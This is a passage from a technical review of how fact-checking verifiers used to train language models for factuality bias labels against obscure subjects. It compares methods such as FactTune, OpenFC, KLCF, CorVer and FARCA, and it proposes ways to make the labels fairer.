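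Tian and colleagues also had people check some of the answers, and the checkers agreed that the trained models made fewer errors. They gave the checkers the title of the Wikipedia article to use, so the human check is good evidence that the software hadn't misread Wikipedia, but it can't show whether the model had stopped mentioning true facts that Wikipedia lacks.

A good part of FactTune's gain is probably real. Wikipedia covers its test subjects well, so the score had limited room to rise through coverage alone. If coverage had risen from 0.9 to 1.0 with 70% of claims true, the apparent error rate would have fallen from 37% to 30%, a 19% reduction, which is much less than the reported 58%. For obscure subjects, coverage starts lower, so a much larger share of an apparent gain could come from the choice of facts.

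Later studies have only partly separated training from testing. Chen and colleagues at Meta used different models to verify claims in training and in testing, but both searched Google. They acknowledge that training against one checking system may bias the model towards that system's quirks, and they had no human check because of the cost. Wang and colleagues trained on saved search results and tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran its own searches. This guards against quirks in the saved documents, but a fact missing from the web would count as an error in both training and testing.

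In the rerun by Amatya and colleagues, the version trained with Lin and colleagues' method scored higher than the untrained model when tested against Wikipedia, but not when tested against the web. Circularity would predict this, since the method scores its training pairs against Wikipedia. But testing against Wikipedia also helped the version trained with the Meta reward, which uses web search. A general shift towards prominent facts, which Wikipedia is more likely to include, might explain both results.

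## How can labels be made fairer where sources are thin?

Models drift towards prominent facts partly because the checker can't confirm less prominent ones, so the most direct remedy is to confirm more of those. Developers can also estimate the missing verdicts, give doubtful verdicts less weight, or change which prompts go into the data. Researchers have tested most of these methods on subjects that Wikipedia covers, so their value for obscure subjects is largely inferred.

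### Searching in several steps

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide after each result whether to search again, open a page or give a verdict, whereas the checkers described so far mostly search once per claim and judge whatever comes back. The model can make up to 30 tool calls, each of which either queries Google or fetches a page and returns a summary. Its verdict can be supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information.

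Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate 4,361 runs in which a larger model, with GPT-5.1 reviewing its steps, reached the right verdict on a claim with a known verdict. Reinforcement learning then trained it on 7,483 claims that it still got wrong at least some of the time. Its average accuracy over six fact-checking benchmarks reached 70.4%, compared with 50.6% for the untrained model with the same tools.

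The gain is less impressive for claims without enough evidence. The table shows the share of these claims that the model recognized on the four benchmarks that include them.

| Benchmark | Untrained model with tools | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims from fact-checkers) | 23.1% | 11.4% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| HealthFC (health) | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 15.7% | 53.9% |

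On AVeriTeC, the trained model gave some other verdict on almost nine in ten claims that annotators couldn't settle. In a labeling pipeline, such a verifier would guess at labels that should be left blank. The Climate-FEVER figure is harder to interpret because its labels rest on five Wikipedia passages per claim, and a web search may well settle a claim that those passages leave open. Wang and colleagues excluded similar claims from another benchmark, SciFact, for this reason. Still, only 45% of the model's refutations on Climate-FEVER matched the dataset's label.

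OpenFC also ignores pages without an identifiable publication date, so that the model can't read anything written after the claim. This filter makes sense for news, but when checking a biography of a village potter, it could exclude an undated page from a local museum. Developers who adapt the method for labeling should probably turn the filter off.

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search a fixed collection up to three times. To discourage lucky guesses, a correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict earns full credit only if the model also cites all the evidence annotators marked, and half credit if it cites more than half. A correct "not enough information" verdict earns full credit without evidence. Training raised label accuracy by up to 22 points, but the researchers had first discarded about 30% of the claims because GPT-4o couldn't reproduce both the label and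 the evidence when given the relevant text. That filter removes annotation errors, but also ambiguous claims, the kind thin sources produce. They also found that larger models tend to avoid "not enough information" because they are more confident, so using a larger verifier may not make the labels fairer.

Searching in steps helps when the evidence is online but the first query missed it. It can't help if the only newspaper that wrote about the potter never put its archive online. Even a large increase in coverage may improve the labels only slightly. In the earlier example of two ten-claim answers, if unverifiable claims counted as false, doubling coverage from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the share of correct labels only from 62% to 69%.

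The extra searching also adds many tool calls. OpenFC makes about nine per claim, so ten answers with 28 claims each would need roughly 2,500, compared with 280 for one search per claim.

Developers can consult several kinds of source. The evaluator *FENCE* (2025) combines a search engine, a knowledge base and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. Combining sources adds coverage only if they have different gaps. Wikidata, for example, is closely tied to Wikipedia, so it would probably add little about people Wikipedia leaves out.

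### Asking the model how sure it is

The version of FactTune that uses no source scores each claim by the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A Llama model answers it 20 times, and the program groups answers that mean the same thing. The score is the share of answers in the largest group, so 15 answers of "cello" give 0.75. The question has to be precise because, as Tian and colleagues point out, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might draw "basketball" as well as "cello", which would lower the score even if the model knew the instrument.

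The largest group of answers doesn't have to agree with the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flutist, the question is the same, so the false claim scores 0.75, just as the cello claim does. The score measures only how settled the model's answer is. Scoring each claim by the share of answers that match it would fix this. If one answer in 20 were "flute", the false claim would score 0.05.

In the original experiments, only the version trained on Wikipedia labels both added correct claims and removed incorrect ones. The confidence version nearly did both. But those tests covered well-known people and common illnesses, where a model's confidence is probably more reliable.

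A developer could also combine the two, using the source's verdict where there is one and the model's confidence elsewhere. Take answer A from earlier, with 6 supported claims, 1 refuted and 3 unverifiable, and suppose that the unverifiable ones have confidences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The score is

(6 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2)/10 = 0.75.

Answer B, with 4 supported and 2 refuted claims, scores 0.67, so A wins with 0.75. Half credit would give A the same score, because these confidences average 0.5. If they averaged 0.2, A would score 0.66 and narrowly lose. The combination thus replaces a single guess at q, the share of unverifiable claims that are true, with an estimate for each claim. This is an untested suggestion, since FactTune uses confidence instead of a source and doesn't combine the two.

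Li and colleagues' related method, KLCF, trains a separate model to judge claims. They sampled eight answers per prompt and checked the claims against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. For their 14-billion-parameter model, this gave about 693,000 verdicts, 17% of them "not enough information". They dropped those and trained the judging model on a sample of the supported and refuted claims. During reinforcement learning, the judging model scores every claim in an answer without looking anything up. Computing the reward this way takes about an eighth as long as checking each claim by search.

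The judging model was correct about 83% of the time on a test set split evenly between supported and refuted claims. The untrained model reached 81% when given a few examples, so most of the ability was there before training. The test set contained no unverifiable claims, which are where a developer most needs the estimate.

Using this reward alone also led the model to say less. On questions built from Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Li and colleagues restored recall by adding a reward for covering a checklist of facts that the untrained model had produced and Wikipedia had confirmed. The best mix of the two rewards reached a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.68. Since the checklist contains only facts confirmed by Wikipedia, it does not reward the model for mentioning true details that Wikipedia lacks.

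The most serious danger of these methods is that they reward errors the model makes consistently. A model that confuses Rangi Te Kanawa with the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, as Amatya and colleagues' model seemed to, might well give Kiri's birthplace for Rangi 20 times out of 20, and the claim would score 1.0. If all three unverifiable claims in answer A were false but had confidences of 0.9, A would score 0.87 and beat B, even though B is more accurate.

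Training on that label makes the error more likely. If the developer measures confidence again with the newly trained model, its confidence in the error is even higher. A different model could answer the questions, but models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could reinforce the original model's errors, and they rely on the Wikipedia verdicts to correct them. This correction is least reliable for claims unlike those Wikipedia can settle.

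### Counting how often names occur together

*Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CorVer, which replaces the verifier with a word count for short factual questions. A small model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, such as "Yo-Yo Ma" and "Paris". The program then counts how often their words appear within 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each other in English Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.3 points if the count is zero, loses 0.1 if it is 1 to 4, gets no points if it is 5 to 19, and gains 0.1 if it is 20 or more. Larger rewards depend on whether the final answer is correct.

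The count tracks accuracy. In a hand check of 700 sentences, 23% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. But it doesn't reflect the relation between the two names, so "Ma was born in Paris" and "Ma died in Paris" get the same score.

Fan and colleagues argue that verifiers based on language models are least reliable for rare entities, because they have the same gaps in knowledge as the model being trained. A word count doesn't rely on a model's memory, but it does rely on Wikipedia, which also has little about rare entities. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of rarity on PopQA by dividing the questions into four groups by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article.

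| Monthly page views | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Gain | OLMo-2-13B, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–224 | 18.9% → 24.4% | 5.5 | 15.6% → 19.3% | 3.7 |
| 224–914 | 16.5% → 21.6% | 5.1 | 13.3% → 17.6% | 4.3 |
| 914–5,293 | 24.5% → 32.9% | 8.4 | 23.7% → 29.3% | 5.5 |
| 5,293–15.1 million | 57.1% → 64.6% | 7.5 | 50.6% → 59.6% | 9.0 |

Accuracy improved in every group, but it rose by more points for popular subjects. Fan and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't solve the problem of rare entities and that its signal is weakest where Wikipedia has little coverage.

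Most of Llama's improvement on PopQA may not come from the word count. Training with only the rewards for correct answers and format raised its accuracy from 28.9% to 34.6%, and adding the count raised it another 0.7 points, to 35.3%. Fan and colleagues don't report how the count's effect varies with popularity. The count mattered more on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 71.3% without it and 76.5% with it.

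When used for labeling, the count is biased against obscure subjects in much the same way as factual precision. A correct sentence about the potter loses 0.3 points if his name and village never appear together in Wikipedia. On average, nearly one in four sentences with a count of zero was correct, and the share could be higher for subjects that Wikipedia barely covers.

The calibration data might be more useful than the penalties. A developer could credit each unverifiable claim with the measured accuracy of sentences that have the same count. Three claims with a count of zero would then together add 0.69 to answer A's total, giving it a score of 0.669 against B's 0.667. These scores are so close that the pair probably shouldn't have a label.

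### Giving doubtful verdicts less weight

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much to trust each verdict by testing whether it depends on the evidence. The verifier scores a claim from −1 to 1 using the supplied text. The program then removes the sentence most similar to the claim from that text, and the verifier scores the claim again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't come from the evidence, so it gets less weight.

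With D for the size of the change, the weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−(D − 0.16)/0.2)).

A claim whose verdict doesn't change has a weight of 0.31. A change of 0.16 gives a weight of 0.5, and large changes bring it close to 1. The claim's contribution to the reward is its score multiplied by this weight.

In a pilot with three verifiers, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more often right. Removing the weights from the full method lowered the average over four hallucination tests by about 0.9 points, from 25.4 to 24.4. The effect is small and was measured in a 3-billion-parameter model. The training questions also came with relevant Wikipedia passages, so the experiment provides little evidence about subjects with few sources.

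For those subjects, the method would reduce but not eliminate the penalty for missing evidence. Xie and colleagues interpret a negative score as a contradiction, but their verifier measures how well the text supports a claim. A claim that the text never mentions may therefore score close to −1. Removing a sentence wouldn't change that score, so the claim would contribute about −0.31 instead of −1.

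A well-founded refutation could lose weight in the same way. The claim is still unsupported without the sentence that contradicts it, so its score stays low. The table applies the weights to answers A and B, assuming that each supported claim scores 1 and each refuted or unverifiable claim scores −1.

| Weights | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts count fully | 0.20 | 0.33 | B |
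| Refuted and unverifiable claims both weigh 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.56 | B |
| Only unverifiable claims weigh 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.33 | A |

The weights change the order only if the verifier can tell the two kinds of claim apart. They would be more useful with a verifier that scores contradiction separately.

FARCA applies its weights to a reward, but a simpler method is possible for preference pairs. A developer could keep a pair only if the same answer wins no matter what share of the unverifiable claims is true. When two answers have the same number of claims, the winner must have at least as many supported claims and no more refuted ones, and the answers must differ in at least one of these counts.

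In the ten-claim example with a coverage of 0.2, this rule would keep 72% of pairs and label 73% of them correctly. Counting unverifiable claims as false would keep 76% of pairs and label 62% of them correctly. These figures assume that the source refutes false claims as readily as it supports true ones. If it refuted only 4% of false claims, the rule would label 65% of its pairs correctly, and the gain would nearly disappear. The rule is untested, and it needs a verifier that can reliably separate refuted claims from unverifiable ones.

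### Changing what goes into the data

The remaining remedies are also proposals, with arithmetic behind them but no experiments.

Developers could group subjects by popularity, measured by page views or search results, and draw the same number of prompts from each group. Page views are easy to obtain, but subjects without a Wikipedia article have none and need a group of their own. Prompts about obscure subjects also add noisy labels, so developers who sample this way should also filter out doubtful pairs.

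Developers could also release the verdict on every claim with its evidence and search date, keeping "unverifiable" as a separate verdict. Anyone could then recompute the labels under another scoring rule without repeating the checks, which isn't possible with a file that contains only the preferred and rejected answers. The benefit depends on the verifier's accuracy, and three-way verdicts are less accurate than two-way ones, but users could at least check the verdicts for mistakes.

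Published datasets could report the share of unverifiable claims for each prompt as well as the overall average. The verdicts that Li and colleagues collected for their 14-billion-parameter model show how much this share can vary between prompts.

| Prompts | Unverifiable claims | Refuted share of the claims Wikipedia could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions asking for an explanation | 12% | 3% |
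| Prompts written to draw long factual answers | 17% | 4% |
| Questions built from Wikipedia articles | 32% | 13% |

The questions built from Wikipedia articles left the most claims unverifiable, even though Wikipedia covers their subjects. They also had the highest share of refuted claims, which suggests that the model was guessing more often. Developers should therefore look more closely at the answers to prompts with a high share of unverifiable claims. They could check these answers against a second source, such as one of the specialist collections discussed earlier, or drop the prompts and report how many they dropped.

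The most informative change would be to label a subset with two sources. Suppose a developer takes 500 pairs, 125 from each of four popularity bands, and labels each pair once with Wikipedia and once with web search. If the preferred answer changes in 20% of pairs, the margin of error on that rate would be about 3.5 percentage points overall and about 7 points within each band, which is small enough to detect a large difference between famous and obscure subjects.

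A multi-step verifier that makes many calls per claim is more practical on a subset of this size. If each answer has about 28 claims, the 500 pairs contain about 28,000 claims, and checking them at nine calls each would take about 250,000 calls.

To find out which label was right, people would need to check the roughly 100 pairs whose preferred answer changed. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid in 2023, checking the 200 answers would cost about $800, though obscure subjects would cost more because they take longer to research. The checkers should also examine some pairs on which the two sources agree, because Wikipedia and the web can repeat the same error or lack the same facts.

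The developer could also use the human verdicts to estimate q for each popularity band. Those estimates could then be used to score the unverifiable claims in the rest of the dataset, instead of assuming that all of them are false or that half are true. The estimates would apply only to the model and source that produced them, so a new model or a better search would require a new sample.
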